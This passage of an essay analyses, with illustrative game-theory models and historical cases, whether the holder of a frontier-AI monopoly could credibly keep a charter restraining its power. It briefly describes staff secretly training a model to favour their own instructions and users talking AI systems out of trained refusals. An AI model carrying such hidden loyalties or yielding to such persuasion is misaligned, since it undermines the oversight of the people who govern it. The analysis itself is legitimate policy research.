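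Fearon also gives two historical cases. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to use its future strength to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a deal was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One main reason was that the Finns did not trust him not to use the islands to demand more. The Soviet Union then attacked, starting a war that both sides had clearly wished to avoid. A state that hands its AI programme to a monopoly is in a similar position to Finland, because it gives up what it would need to resist the next demand.

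These cases suggest that the self-help argument depends less on premise 3 than it first appears to. A critic might answer premise 3 by showing that the holder has a stable constitution, honest leaders and a long record of restraint. Fearon would reply that the same honest leaders may act differently, even with unchanged aims, once the other side can no longer punish them for it. To defend the charter, its supporters must show that the holder will still have a reason to keep it after the balance of power has changed.

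In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu makes a related argument about politics within a country. He argues that the Coase theorem does not apply to politics. The theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal rights. Although courts enforce contracts between citizens, no outside body can enforce one against whoever controls the courts and the army. Other people therefore can't rely on paying the powerful to choose good policies, so it matters who holds power.

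Other states could offer the holder of an AI monopoly money, chips or recognition to keep its charter, but the holder could accept these and break the charter later. If it gave up its systems first, it would have to trust the other states to keep providing what they promised. A dictator who blocks a reform that would make his country richer has the same difficulty. The citizens could offer to pay him to allow the reform, but as long as he stays in power, he can take the money and cancel it. If he gives up power first, the citizens can stop paying. The deal would benefit both sides, but it fails because neither can bind itself to its promise, not because the dictator is greedy.

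A laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*, supports this theory. Commitment problems affected the results, and participants did better as a group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if the two sides had unequal means of doing so. The experiment is good evidence for the logic but weak evidence about states, because researchers can enforce whatever commitments the rules of the game allow, while the members of a monopoly would have no one to enforce theirs.

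### When would lost cooperation be enough?

States do keep many agreements that nobody enforces, usually because they expect to need each other again. A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how far that expectation could restrain the holder.

Let *G* be what the holder gains, once, by breaking the charter. From the following year, other states punish it by withholding cooperation such as trade, skilled workers and chipmaking machines, which costs the holder *L* a year. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value the holder places today on one unit that it will receive a year from now. The total loss, in today's terms, is

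*dL* + *d*²*L* + *d*³*L* + … = *dL*/(1 − *d*)

The holder keeps the charter if this loss is at least as large as *G*. With *d* = 0.9, the total is nine times the annual loss:

| Gain from breaking the charter (*G*) | Annual loss (*L*) | Total loss | What the holder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 90 | Keeps the charter |
| 50 | 2 | 18 | Breaks it |
| 120 | 10 | 90 | Breaks it |
| 15 | 2 | 18 | Keeps it |

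In the first row, the holder still needs its partners. In the second, the monopoly has made it much less dependent on them. Its own systems design the chips, run the factories and do the research, so it loses 2 a year in a boycott instead of 10. Its aims and patience are unchanged, but it now breaks the charter. A more patient holder might still comply, but with *L* = 2 its discount factor would have to be above 0.96. If the monopoly made the holder fully self-sufficient, *L* would be zero and no amount of patience would make it comply.

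The formula also assumes that the boycott lasts forever. In the first row, where an annual loss of 10 is enough to deter the holder, the other states would have to keep up the boycott for at least eight years before the holder's losses exceeded its gain of 50. Each would be tempted to make a separate deal sooner. A state the holder had conquered could not join the boycott at all, which is the gunslingers' problem again.

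The last row favours the charter. If AI made the holder enormously rich, it might have little left to gain from its neighbours' land, factories or money, and even a small loss would then deter it from seizing them. Patell and Guest partly agree, since a country that could outgrow its rivals and enjoy their good opinion might not want to rule the world as a tyrant. But they doubt that this would be enough on its own to make a promise credible. The holder might also want things that stay just as valuable as it grows richer, such as safety from a future rival.

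### A permanent shift in power

A weaker state that sees the shift coming can act before it happens, by refusing to sign, building its own systems, sabotaging the holder's project or, in the extreme, going to war. The repeated game omits these options because it assumes that the weaker state waits and then punishes. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains when a state would choose war.

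Suppose the holder and another state have something worth 100 to divide in each of ten periods, 1,000 in total, and that both care as much about the last period as about the first. These numbers are illustrative too. If the state resists now, it has a 0.5 probability of winning everything and pays a cost of 150 either way. Resistance is therefore worth

0.5 × 1,000 − 150 = 350

If the state signs the charter instead, the holder becomes so strong after the first period that resistance is worthless. Before then, the holder can give the state at most the whole of the first period, which is worth 100. It can also promise a share of the other nine periods, but the state has no reason to believe the promise, because by then the holder could take all 900 without a fight. Since 100 is less than the 350 that resisting now is worth, the state resists.

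An equal split of all ten periods would give each side 500. If the holder also loses 150 by fighting, each side can expect only 350 from a fight, so both would prefer the split. They fail to agree because the holder cannot commit to the split for the last nine periods, not because either side is greedy or mistaken.

The breakdown occurs because the shift in power is permanent. If the holder's advantage lasted only from the second period through the fourth, the state would get 100 in the first period and perhaps nothing in the next three. In the fifth, it would regain its original strength and could resist again, with 600 still to divide. Fighting then would be worth 0.5 × 600 − 150 = 150 to each side, so both would prefer an equal split of 300 each. The state would receive 400 in all, more than it could expect from resisting at the start. A charter becomes possible in this case because the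 holder knows that it will again face a state able to resist.

Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount one side can secure by force grows by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total to be divided minus the amounts the two sides could each secure by fighting now. In the example with a permanent shift, the amount the holder can secure by force rises from 350 to 900, an increase of 550. The surplus is 1,000 − 350 − 350 = 300, which is less than 550, so no believable offer can keep the peace. Powell finds the same condition behind preventive wars, surprise attacks, and disputes over territory that makes its owner stronger.

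The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Powell discusses a model in which each piece of territory a state gives up makes its opponent a little stronger. If strength changes smoothly, the two sides never fight. The stronger side makes one demand after another, each just small enough that the other prefers accepting it to fighting. A sudden jump in strength can start a war, but only if the jump is fairly large. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the chance of victory must jump by at least a quarter.

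A state that joined an AI monopoly in stages could also end up unable to resist, even if it had good reasons to agree to each stage. It might first accept a limit on training, then hand over its largest data centres, and later let its best researchers leave. If it foresaw that one of those steps would leave it suddenly helpless, it would be most likely to refuse that step.

The example also shows which states have a reason to resist. At the same cost of 150, resistance is worth more than the holder's best offer of 100 only if its chance of success is above 25 percent. A great power or a large coalition may have such a chance, but a small country almost certainly does not. It would sign and take the 100 even if it was sure that the holder would later break the charter. The commitment problem therefore suggests that the strongest outsiders will resist while they still can, and that the weakest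 may join because their alternatives are worse. It does not support the prediction that no state will join a monopoly.

The argument also doesn't require a holder that wants to conquer anybody. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later invasion. A nuclear power outside the monopoly could probably deter an invasion, so the terms of that peace are its more realistic worry. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Under a charter, that dangerous period would begin as soon as other governments believed the monopoly would succeed.

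### Power shift and type shift

Patell and Guest combine these ideas and apply them to AI. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it had a decisive strategic advantage, and they identify two problems.

The **power-shift problem** is that a promise made today must still hold when the holder is far stronger. A country's good record shows how it behaves while others can hurt it, and may be a poor guide to how it would behave if they could not. Penalties also become weaker deterrents, because a sum of money that looks enormous now may be trivial to a country whose economy AI has multiplied. Reputation matters less too, because other states punish a bad reputation in later dealings, and the holder may not need to deal with them. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would want to punish their leaders for breaking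 a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States appeared to benefit.

In the paper's model, a state may be restrained or aggressive. An aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Other states therefore learn very little from a signature. A restrained state would sign because it meant to keep its promise, and an aggressive one would usually sign too, because it wants others to leave it alone until it is strong enough to ignore them. The two behave differently only in special circumstances. For example, an aggressive state might prefer an early war to having an advantage it could not use.

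The **type-shift problem** is that a restrained state may become an aggressive one. New people may take office, or the same people may change their minds as domination comes within reach. No government has ever had so much power, so nobody can check how leaders behave with it, and outsiders may assume the worst.

Suppose a restrained holder turns aggressive with probability *p*. Another state would lose *c* by fighting now and *V* if the holder later turned on it. The state stays peaceful only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. For example, if it would lose 30 by fighting and 100 by being betrayed, it can accept a risk of up to 30 percent.

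A charter is supposed to last for a long time, so even a small yearly risk adds up. If the holder had a 2 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the total risk would pass 30 percent in the eighteenth year. Supporters of a charter would have to argue that the yearly risk is much lower, that it falls over time, or that the dangerous period is short. For a country with no chance of winning, though, fighting may be as bad as being betrayed. The ratio is then 1, and the country stays peaceful at any level of risk, as the weak state did in the ten-period example.

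The two problems need different remedies. Regular elections and a free press might make a type shift less likely or easier to reverse, but they would not make other states stronger. A penalty that grew with the holder's economy would help with the power shift, but an aggressive new leader might still accept it. A charter has to deal with both problems, because either one alone could give the holder enough reason to break it.

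### How could a charter fail in practice?

These models do not say who would break the charter or how. Forethought's proposed project, described earlier, is detailed enough to show several possibilities.

The plainest reason is a *change of aims*, in which the holder's governing body stays in control of the systems but decides to use them differently. This may not require greed. Powell describes a separate mechanism that depends on the cost of staying on guard. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if the United States had to keep paying indefinitely to deter the Soviet Union, the cost would drive it to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the country might then have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best moment. The holder of an AI monopoly would have to search the world for secret AI projects for as long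 as the monopoly lasted, and might decide that removing a suspect government was cheaper than watching it. But Eisenhower did not start that war, and his successors kept paying for deterrence for decades, so leaders do not always act on such calculations.

A *seizure by the host state* could leave the holder unable to keep the charter's promises, even if its officials still wanted to. Half of the data centres in Forethought's design would be in the United States, where the president could send in troops or Congress could nationalise the facilities. The other founders' kill switches and their parts of the encrypted weights would matter most in this case, provided that they worked against a government that physically held the machines.

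*Capture by staff* would need less visible force. A small group of engineers and managers would train and test the models and control access to them. If they trained a model to favour their own instructions, the board might keep voting without noticing that its votes no longer decided anything. Past rulers depended on thousands of soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse an order. A group that controlled AI systems able to do the same work would need the consent of far fewer people.

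A voting bloc could take over without breaking any rules. Under Forethought's rules, six of the nine founders could amend the treaty if they had two thirds of the votes. Suppose the eight smaller founders owned equal shares and every share carried a vote. The United States and five of the others would have about 61 percent. If later members holding a little over 5 percent voted with them, they could rewrite the treaty against the wishes of the other three founders. A country like Japan might therefore have a vote in every major decision and still lose the protection it had joined for.

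The least dramatic possibility is *reinterpretation*, in which the holder changes what it takes the charter's words to mean without changing the text. Patell and Guest mention a precedent from the United States, where the law requires presidents to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days. In 2011, the government's lawyers argued that air strikes in Libya did not amount to "hostilities", so the limit did not apply. Seven years later, they argued that strikes on Syria were not war "in the constitutional sense". Tighter wording is hard to write. A 2014 bill to strengthen Congress's control, which never became law, would have covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. An attack by AI-derived weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

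The same could happen to a promise not to use AI to violate another country's sovereignty. The holder might classify disabling a foreign data centre as a safety inspection, or an influence campaign as public information. The holder's interpretation would be final if no independent body could overrule it.

These failures differ in how much warning they give. Troops outside a data centre would be obvious, and other states could immediately use whatever hedge they had. Reinterpretation of the charter and capture by staff might never produce a clear moment to act. A government that would retaliate against an open breach may hesitate over a doubtful reading of one clause, and then of another, until its hedge is out of date.

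### What do the models leave out?

Both worked examples assume that each side knows exactly what the holder will be able to do, which real governments would not know. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would want to use it. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 40, 50 and 30 percent for these three steps gives a 6 percent risk. A fairly modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war, even if it would never satisfy an adversary who was certain that the United States would get the advantage and use it. They also note that if the adversary expects to catch up, a promise needs to hold only until then.

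A chartered monopoly would remove some of this comfort. The charter would leave little doubt about who was going to be ahead, and with the second probability at 100 percent, the risk in the example doubles to 12 percent. The members would also have promised not to build competing systems, so they could not expect to catch up unless the monopoly had an end date. A charter that let them start again after a fixed period would be more credible than a permanent one, as in the example where the state recovered its strength, but it would also bring back the race that the monopoly was meant to stop.

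Uncertainty can also make things worse. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government might attack to prevent an advantage that the holder could never have obtained. Better information would not necessarily make an attack less likely. Powell recounts that Britain made concessions in the 1930s partly because it did not know how much Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it learned more.

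The models' other large omission is that they treat the holder as a single actor. A joint body would contain governments that disagree about trade, territory and their relations with each other. To betray an outsider, enough of them would have to agree on the victim and on how to divide the gains. Nobody could enforce that division, so they would face a commitment problem of their own. A country like the Netherlands might reasonably fear that a partner willing to break the charter against Brazil would later break it against the Netherlands. Members with opposed interests thus have a selfish reason to defend the rights of outsiders. Models with one holder and one victim leave this reason out, so their results are too pessimistic for a body whose members have real power over it. The results fit much better where one member could act alone.

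Divisions inside the holder can also lead it to break the charter. Powell shows that a faction may start a war that harms its own country if the war helps it stay in power. Suppose the group in charge of the holder receives 80 percent of the benefits while it is in office and 20 percent when it is out. If it keeps the charter, there are 100 units to divide but only an even chance of staying in office, so it expects 50. Breaking the charter destroys a fifth of the benefits but raises the group's chance of staying to 90 percent, so it expects about 59. The group gains about 9 units even though the holder as a whole loses 20. An outside government that considered only the holder's collective interest would wrongly conclude that the charter was safe.

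## Can institutions restrain a holder that no state can resist?

Premise 1 of the self-help argument is that no authority can compel the holder to keep the charter. States keep thousands of treaties without an enforcer, so the lack of one does not by itself show that a charter would fail. Institutionalism, realism's main rival on this question, is a family of theories about how rules and organisations sustain cooperation between states with no government above them. Robert Keohane, one of its founders, argued in *The demand for international regimes* (1982) that if conflict is the rule in world politics, lasting patterns of cooperation most need explaining.

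In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane adopted the realist picture of states as selfish and rational, with no common ruler, and tried to show that they would often cooperate anyway. He therefore accepted premise 1 but disagreed with realists about what follows from it.

### How rules can work without an enforcer

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states promise each other to stop developing a weapon. Each gains 3 if both keep the promise and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that state gains 5 and the other gets nothing. Each state does better by breaking the promise, whatever the other does, so two selfish states end up with 1 each when both could have had 3.

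An institution, in this debate, is a set of rules that states negotiate for their dealings with each other, often with an organisation to run it. Mearsheimer, who rejects the theory, describes four ways in which such rules might change the calculation:

- Rules make states deal with each other more often. A cheat then risks its later gains and its reputation, and its victim gets a chance to pay it back.
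- Rules tie separate issues together, so that a state that cheats over arms may suffer for it over trade.
- Rules produce information. Monitoring makes it easier to catch a cheat and gives victims an early warning.
- Rules lower the cost of bargaining, because governments do not have to negotiate every deal from scratch.

### Mearsheimer against Keohane and Martin

Mearsheimer's objections draw on his two obstacles to cooperation, cheating and relative gains. In military affairs, institutional mechanisms may act too late against what Charles Lipson, on whose work he draws, called "swift, decisive defection". They also address only cheating, whereas states worry about relative gains even if nobody cheats. Mearsheimer also thinks the strongest states design institutions to keep or enlarge their share of power, so he would expect the leading AI power to write a charter that suited itself.

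Mearsheimer supports the point about relative gains with studies of advanced technology. Stephen Krasner found that governments negotiating over international communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about relative gains. Michael Mastanduno found much the same in American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. These cases are closer to AI than most treaties, and some involve close allies. But Mearsheimer agrees that fear for survival can hardly explain the same concern in trade talks between the United States and the European Community. The studies show that governments guard a technological lead, but they don't show that self-help is the reason.

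Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, reply that institutions matter for security too. Realists advise states to assume the worst because states know so little about each other. A state that knows more can safely adopt a less defensive policy, so realists, who have always valued intelligence, ought to value institutions that supply it. Keohane and Martin add that relative gains matter more in some conditions than in others, citing Duncan Snidal, who showed that such gains hardly affect cooperation when the total benefits are large or when more than two states take part.

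A frontier AI monopoly might well meet Snidal's first condition, since safe AI could enrich every member. It seems less likely to meet his second, which is that there are many states of similar strength. In such a group, a country that falls behind one partner may pull ahead of another, but under a monopoly all the other countries would fall behind the same holder.

Keohane and Martin also point to evidence that rules change behaviour. Ronald Mitchell found that treaty rules about the tanks on oil tankers sharply reduced deliberate discharges at sea, even after allowing for other explanations. John Duffield found that NATO's rules kept its members' conventional forces at stable levels that the balance of power could not explain. Both findings count against Mearsheimer's claim that institutions have no effect of their own. But neither case tests whether rules can restrain a state that could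 do without its partners, because tanker owners need other countries' ports and NATO's members needed each other.

Keohane and Martin write that institutions are rooted in power and interest and achieve nothing between two states whose interests conflict completely. In *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, Robert Jervis argues that realists and neoliberals disagree over how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states want security. Institutions can resolve conflicts that leave both sides worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A holder that profits from breaking its charter is harder to restrain, because better rules and fuller information would not remove that profit.

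### What a monopoly does to each mechanism

In the earlier example, each state can hurt the other by cheating, but under a monopoly only the holder can. The holder gets 5 by breaking the charter and 3 by keeping it, whatever the other state does, because that state can no longer reduce the 5 to 1. The mechanisms would therefore have to work without the threat of retaliation.

Providing **information** is the institutional function most likely to survive. Inspectors can report on a strong state as well as on a weak one, and their reports may calm governments that would otherwise assume the worst. But a warning helps only a state that can still act on it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, add that military and civilian AI are so closely integrated that monitoring would require access to a state's military and economic secrets. The holder could refuse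 that access or withdraw it later. Expelling the inspectors would at least be visible to every government, and a state with a hedge could respond before the holder's lead grew further.

**Lower bargaining costs** do not depend on equality either. A holder that supplied AI services to 150 countries would save a great deal by using one set of rules and one complaints office. That gives it a reason to keep the institution running, but hardly a reason to obey the clauses that protect other states' survival. The institution also helps the other states coordinate. Keohane and Martin describe institutions as "constructed focal points", which single out one of several arrangements that many governments could converge on. States that agree in advance on what counts as a breach can respond together faster, which matters most when none of them could respond alone.

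**Linking issues** works as long as the weaker state controls something the stronger one wants. During the Falklands War of 1982, Britain needed its European partners to impose sanctions on Argentina, and the European Community let it link sanctions to members' budget contributions. Britain had more trouble outside the Community. Japan at first refused to help, and the United States waited until war had broken out. The Netherlands could similarly link the AI charter to its chipmaking machines, until the holder learned to build its own machines. The holder could also link issues, for example by offering a country better models in return for its vote or a military base.

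**Reputation** matters less to a holder that needs few partners, Patell and Guest argue. But local governments would still be valuable partners, because their help would make secret AI projects easier to find. A holder with a record of broken promises might lose that help and have to rely on spying or force.

A recent model of AI development illustrates how much these mechanisms owe to the strength of the other parties. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, describes a consortium of developers that audit each other and punish cheats. Let *a* be the frequency of audits, *s* the severity of punishment and *t* the time until the next agreed milestone. The probability that a member defects is then at most

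1/(1 + *ast*)

If the product *ast* is 9, the limit is 10 percent. If *s* is zero, the limit is 100 percent, no matter how often auditors visit. In the model, *s* also measures how much a developer suffers from each unit of its rivals' technical capability. A monopolist's rivals have almost no capability at the frontier, so they can do it almost no harm, whatever the value of *s*. Young gives an intuition for the formula but no proof, and nobody has measured its terms. The formula is useful here only because it distinguishes detecting cheating from being able to punish it.

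### Why would a dominant state bind itself?

If other states cannot punish the holder, they may still hope that it restrains itself for its own reasons. G. John Ikenberry developed this idea in *After Victory* (2001), a book about the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and the end of the Cold War. A state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, go home, or build an order that they accept. To win their acceptance, it must reassure them that it will neither exploit nor abandon them. It does this by joining institutions that are hard to leave and give weaker states a say.

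In return, the dominant state can write rules at the height of its power that may still favour it after its lead shrinks. It also saves money, because willing partners need less supervision than conquered subjects. Suppose that it could extract 100 a year by force but would spend 60 on soldiers and police, leaving 40. If it binds itself and asks for only 70, its partners largely supervise themselves, and after costs of 10 it keeps 60, which is 20 more than it would keep by using force.

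AI could reverse that result. If automated surveillance and weapons cut the cost of ruling by force from 60 to 10, domination would yield 90 and restraint would still yield 60. A holder that expected to stay ahead forever would also have no reason to insure against decline, but its individual leaders might. A government that fears losing the next election may want a charter that binds its successors.

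Ikenberry's main evidence is the period after 1945. In his reply to Mearsheimer, John Ruggie recounts that American officials pursued institutional aims in dealing with the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and that realists opposed them each time. According to *Crisis of the Old Order*, the opening chapter of Ikenberry's later book *Liberal Leviathan*, the United States supplied security and open markets, and the Western powers bound themselves together in pacts of mutual restraint. West Germany and Japan, both recent enemies, grew into two of the world's three largest economies. A state that cared only about relative gains would hardly have helped them grow.

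Realists answer that the weaker states had alternatives to the American alliance. Mearsheimer regards NATO as an instrument of American power against the Soviet Union, and he credits the balance between the two superpowers with keeping the peace. An ally that felt bullied could have become neutral or sought terms with Moscow. France left NATO's military command in 1966, though it stayed in the alliance. Washington also wanted strong allies to help contain the Soviet Union. Under a frontier AI monopoly, there would be no second superpower for the holder to fear or for weaker states to turn to.

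The end of the Cold War tested this answer. In 1990, Mearsheimer predicted that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken. Five years later, Keohane and Martin replied that both were expanding. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry 1998) attributes their survival to the binding effect of institutions and to American restraint.

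Charles Glaser (2003), in *Structural Realism in a more complex world*, gives two other reasons why the major powers did not form an alliance against the United States. The American lead was so large that an alliance would probably have failed, and most of these powers believed that the United States meant them no harm. If they did not resist because they thought it was hopeless, their behaviour fits premise 2 and is no evidence of restraint. If they trusted Washington, a charter has better prospects. But Glaser adds that a much more unified Europe would have had the resources to match the United States, and that American aggression would probably have driven Europeans to unite, so they had a fallback if their trust proved misplaced.

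Institutions also could not prevent the United States from invading Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. Ikenberry (2019) considers how well his argument stands up to that war and to what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-war order. Both cases suggest that a dominant state can bind itself to institutions for decades and still loosen those ties when a new government wants to.

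### Can self-help recommend joining?

Glaser is a realist who thinks the pursuit of security can itself lead states to cooperate. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95), he objects that many realists consider the risks of cooperation but neglect those of competition. A state may lose the arms race it starts, or frighten a rival that only wanted to be safe. Even a government that cares only about survival should compare the two dangers, and it will sometimes prefer arms control. Glaser also treats institutions as a means to security, alongside armies and alliances. When an institution is the best means available, a state that does not help create it makes itself less safe.

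By Glaser's reasoning, a country with no chance of winning an AI race could join a monopoly out of self-help. But that conclusion depends on what happens if cooperation fails. Jervis (1978) showed that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm and when defence has the advantage over attack. An arms control treaty can limit the harm, because a victim of cheating still has its remaining weapons. A state that gives up frontier AI may have nothing comparable left. Glaser's reasoning therefore supports mutual limits and inspections, which a state can abandon if others cheat, better than it supports trusting a holder completely. His reasoning changes premise 4 from a prohibition to a comparison of risks, but it does not affect premise 1.

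In *Realists as Idealists*, Mearsheimer (2011) grants Glaser's theory for the sake of argument and asks which state would follow it first. By Glaser's own account, great powers have often been reckless. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all started wars that ended in their destruction. The first cautious state would live among others that might be just as reckless, and it could not count on allies to arrive in time. Its best protection would be to become much stronger than everyone else, perhaps even by attacking a rising power early. Mearsheimer concludes that Glaser would have to persuade almost all the great powers to follow his theory at about the same time.

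A treaty can solve part of this problem if it takes effect only when every major power has signed, so that nobody has to go first. But signing does not stop later governments from being reckless. Mearsheimer's advice is also more useful to some states than to others. The United States could follow it by insisting on control of the project, but Brazil has no way to become the strongest power and must decide which danger is smaller.

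### Protection in return for obedience

David Lake denies that all states live in anarchy. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he argues that some weaker states accept a stronger state's right to decide certain matters for them in return for protection and order. He distinguishes this authority from coercion because the weaker state regards the commands as rightful, as long as the stronger one keeps its side of the bargain. Lake estimated how subordinate countries were to the United States partly from the American troops they hosted and whether they had independent allies. The more subordinate countries spent a smaller share of their income on defence.

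Lake's findings count against the prediction that no government will ever rely on another's strength. They weaken premise 1 less, because the subordinate states he describes take orders from the dominant state and cannot give it any. They can only stop accepting its commands as legitimate, and it must then use force where it used to rely on consent. The holder of an AI monopoly would face the same restraint at first but would escape it as force became easier to use.

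If the United States could run a joint body's systems without its partners, the other members would be giving up autonomy for protection, much as the subordinate states in Lake's theory do. Their votes would protect them only while Washington valued their consent.

### A union without a master

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney argues that both anarchy and hierarchy endanger people's security. He proposes an alternative he calls "negarchy", a union whose members restrain one another so that none becomes the master. His leading example is the United States from 1787 to 1861, when the states gave up making war on each other but kept their militias, and the federal government had only a small army and divided powers.

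James Madison estimated in *The Federalist* No. 46 (1788) that the country could support a standing army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, and that nearly half a million armed citizens would oppose it. A federal government that tried to rule by force would have been outnumbered roughly seventeen to one or worse. The Constitution's limits on that government could be enforced because the states and their citizens held most of the weapons.

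Deudney's reply contradicts premise 1. The members of such a union can compel its government because they control the means it would need to act against them. In a joint AI project, those means would include data centres, chips, skilled staff and model weights. Voting would matter only if it determined who could use them.

The members would then have to choose how many of them must agree before anyone can run the systems. Suppose there are nine equal members, and that a technical lock, if engineers can build a reliable one, enforces their choice:

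| Members whose consent is required | Smallest group that can break the charter | Smallest group that can stop the systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |

A higher approval threshold protects the union's members better but makes the union easier to paralyse. If six of the nine members must approve, those six can turn on the other three. If all nine must approve, no member can be betrayed without its consent, but any one government can shut everything down, perhaps during an emergency.

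Young imagines a different balance, in which the core members of a consortium share model weights in real time, so that each has the latest systems and can resist the others. To qualify, a member might need a fifth of the computing capacity of today's leading laboratories and 80 percent of the best performance on standard tests. Sanctions against a member that cheated would start automatically within 72 hours and cut off its access to the shared weights. But it could keep the weights it had already copied and begin racing the others. Members strong enough to restrain each other are also strong enough to compete, and a monopoly was meant to remove the danger of that competition.

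The American example has limits. The union broke apart in 1861 over slavery, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the civil war. Its internal checks also did little for the people it excluded, since for more than seventy years the states restrained one another while enslaving millions of people and taking land from Native Americans. Members of an AI project might defend outsiders for fear of being the next victims, but this history shows that they might also agree to exploit outsiders and share the gains.

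### Who could compel the holder?

Only Deudney's reply defeats premise 1, and only for members with real control over the systems. Even a founder such as Japan, with its kill switch and its share of the encrypted weights, would lack that control if the United States could restart the project alone, using the data centres in its own territory.

The leading state's own legal system could be a second source of authority. Keohane and Martin cite research on the European Court of Justice, which turned political disputes into legal ones with the help of lawyers and judges in the member countries. European law is now deeply embedded in those countries' legal systems. If Congress made the AI charter part of American law, American judges could order American officials to obey it, and many would. But Congress could also repeal the law, and a president who controlled the systems might ignore the judges.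 The division of power within the host country, as well as within the project, determines whether this reply defeats premise 1 or only weakens it.

Keohane, Ikenberry and Lake weaken the premise but do not refute it. They explain why a holder with no superior might still keep its word while it needs partners, expects to decline or finds that using force takes a lot of resources. Most of these reasons would be strongest at the founding and would fade as the holder's lead grew. The other states therefore have reason to secure their share of physical control at the start, when the holder still wants their chips, money and signatures.

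Outsiders such as Brazil could not even do that, and would depend on the members' goodwill even if the members restrained one another perfectly.

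## Which devices could make the holder's promise credible?

Researchers have proposed several devices to give members physical control over a frontier AI monopoly: chips kept abroad as a deposit, model weights that no single government can unlock, processors that refuse forbidden work, and weapons that cannot fire first. Most of these devices do not yet exist in a form that could restrain a great power. Patell and Guest divide them into two groups. Costly signals use a cost to show what a state intends or to change what it will later want. "Foreclosure guarantees" remove the option of attacking, so the state's intentions no longer matter.

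### Four costly signals

Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek. The signals differ in when the state incurs the cost and in whether the total cost depends on how the state behaves.

| Signal | When the state pays | Does the bill depend on its later behaviour? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break |
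| Sunk cost | Now | No | Money spent on mobilising an army |
| Installment cost | Later, often in a stream | No | Upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's country |
| Reducible cost | Now, with a possible refund | Yes | Bomb shelters, which pay for themselves if war comes |

Most of these examples come from research on threats, where a state wants to prove that it will fight. The holder of an AI monopoly has to prove that it will not, and sunk and installment costs are nearly useless for that.

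Suppose domination is worth 200 to an aggressive holder and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would cost either of them 50. Other states will attack unless the holder first spends a large sum to show its good faith. A restrained holder would pay up to 50, since beyond that the war is cheaper. An aggressive holder would pay up to 250, because the payment both averts the war and secures domination. It will therefore match any payment a restrained holder would make, and other states learn nothing from it. Installment costs fail for the same reason. The holder owes them whether or not it keeps its promise, so they make betrayal no less attractive.

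A reducible cost, such as a deposit of assets that the holder forfeits if it attacks, can change the holder's behaviour. If domination is worth 200 to an aggressive holder, a deposit of 250 means it would lose 50 by attacking, so it keeps its promise. With a deposit of only 100, it would still gain 100 by attacking. The deposit does not reveal whether the holder is aggressive, because both kinds of holder would make it, but a large enough deposit leads both to keep the promise.

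Tying hands could work in the same way, but voters or foreign governments would have to impose the penalty, and they may be unwilling or unable to. Patell and Guest suggest changes to American law that would at least increase the political penalty. Under current law, a president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can limit the notice to eight members of Congress and can extend that restriction after 180 days. Closing gaps like this would make a secret attack harder to hide from Congress, but it would not enable any foreign state to stop one.

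### Removing the option to attack

A foreclosure guarantee could mean that the AI lacks a dangerous capability, such as designing a weapon that disarms a nuclear power. Or it could mean that the AI has the capability but refuses to use it, even when its operator asks. If other states could be sure of either, they would not have to predict who will govern the holder in ten years or how powerful it will be.

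Neither version is easy to build. Dangerous abilities may appear unprompted as a system becomes more generally capable, so developers would have to find and remove them. Refusal is also unreliable, because users have often persuaded AI systems to do things their developers trained them not to do.

### From an American promise to a charter

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries, and they leave agreements among several countries to future research. Some devices are easier to run if the holder is a joint body, because members can place their own staff in the laboratories and their own guards at the data centres, whereas an adversary would have to rely on spies or visiting inspectors. Members can also make the devices a condition of founding the project. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely at present that the United States would give up so much sovereignty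 on its own initiative. It might give up more in exchange for money, chips and the end of competing projects.

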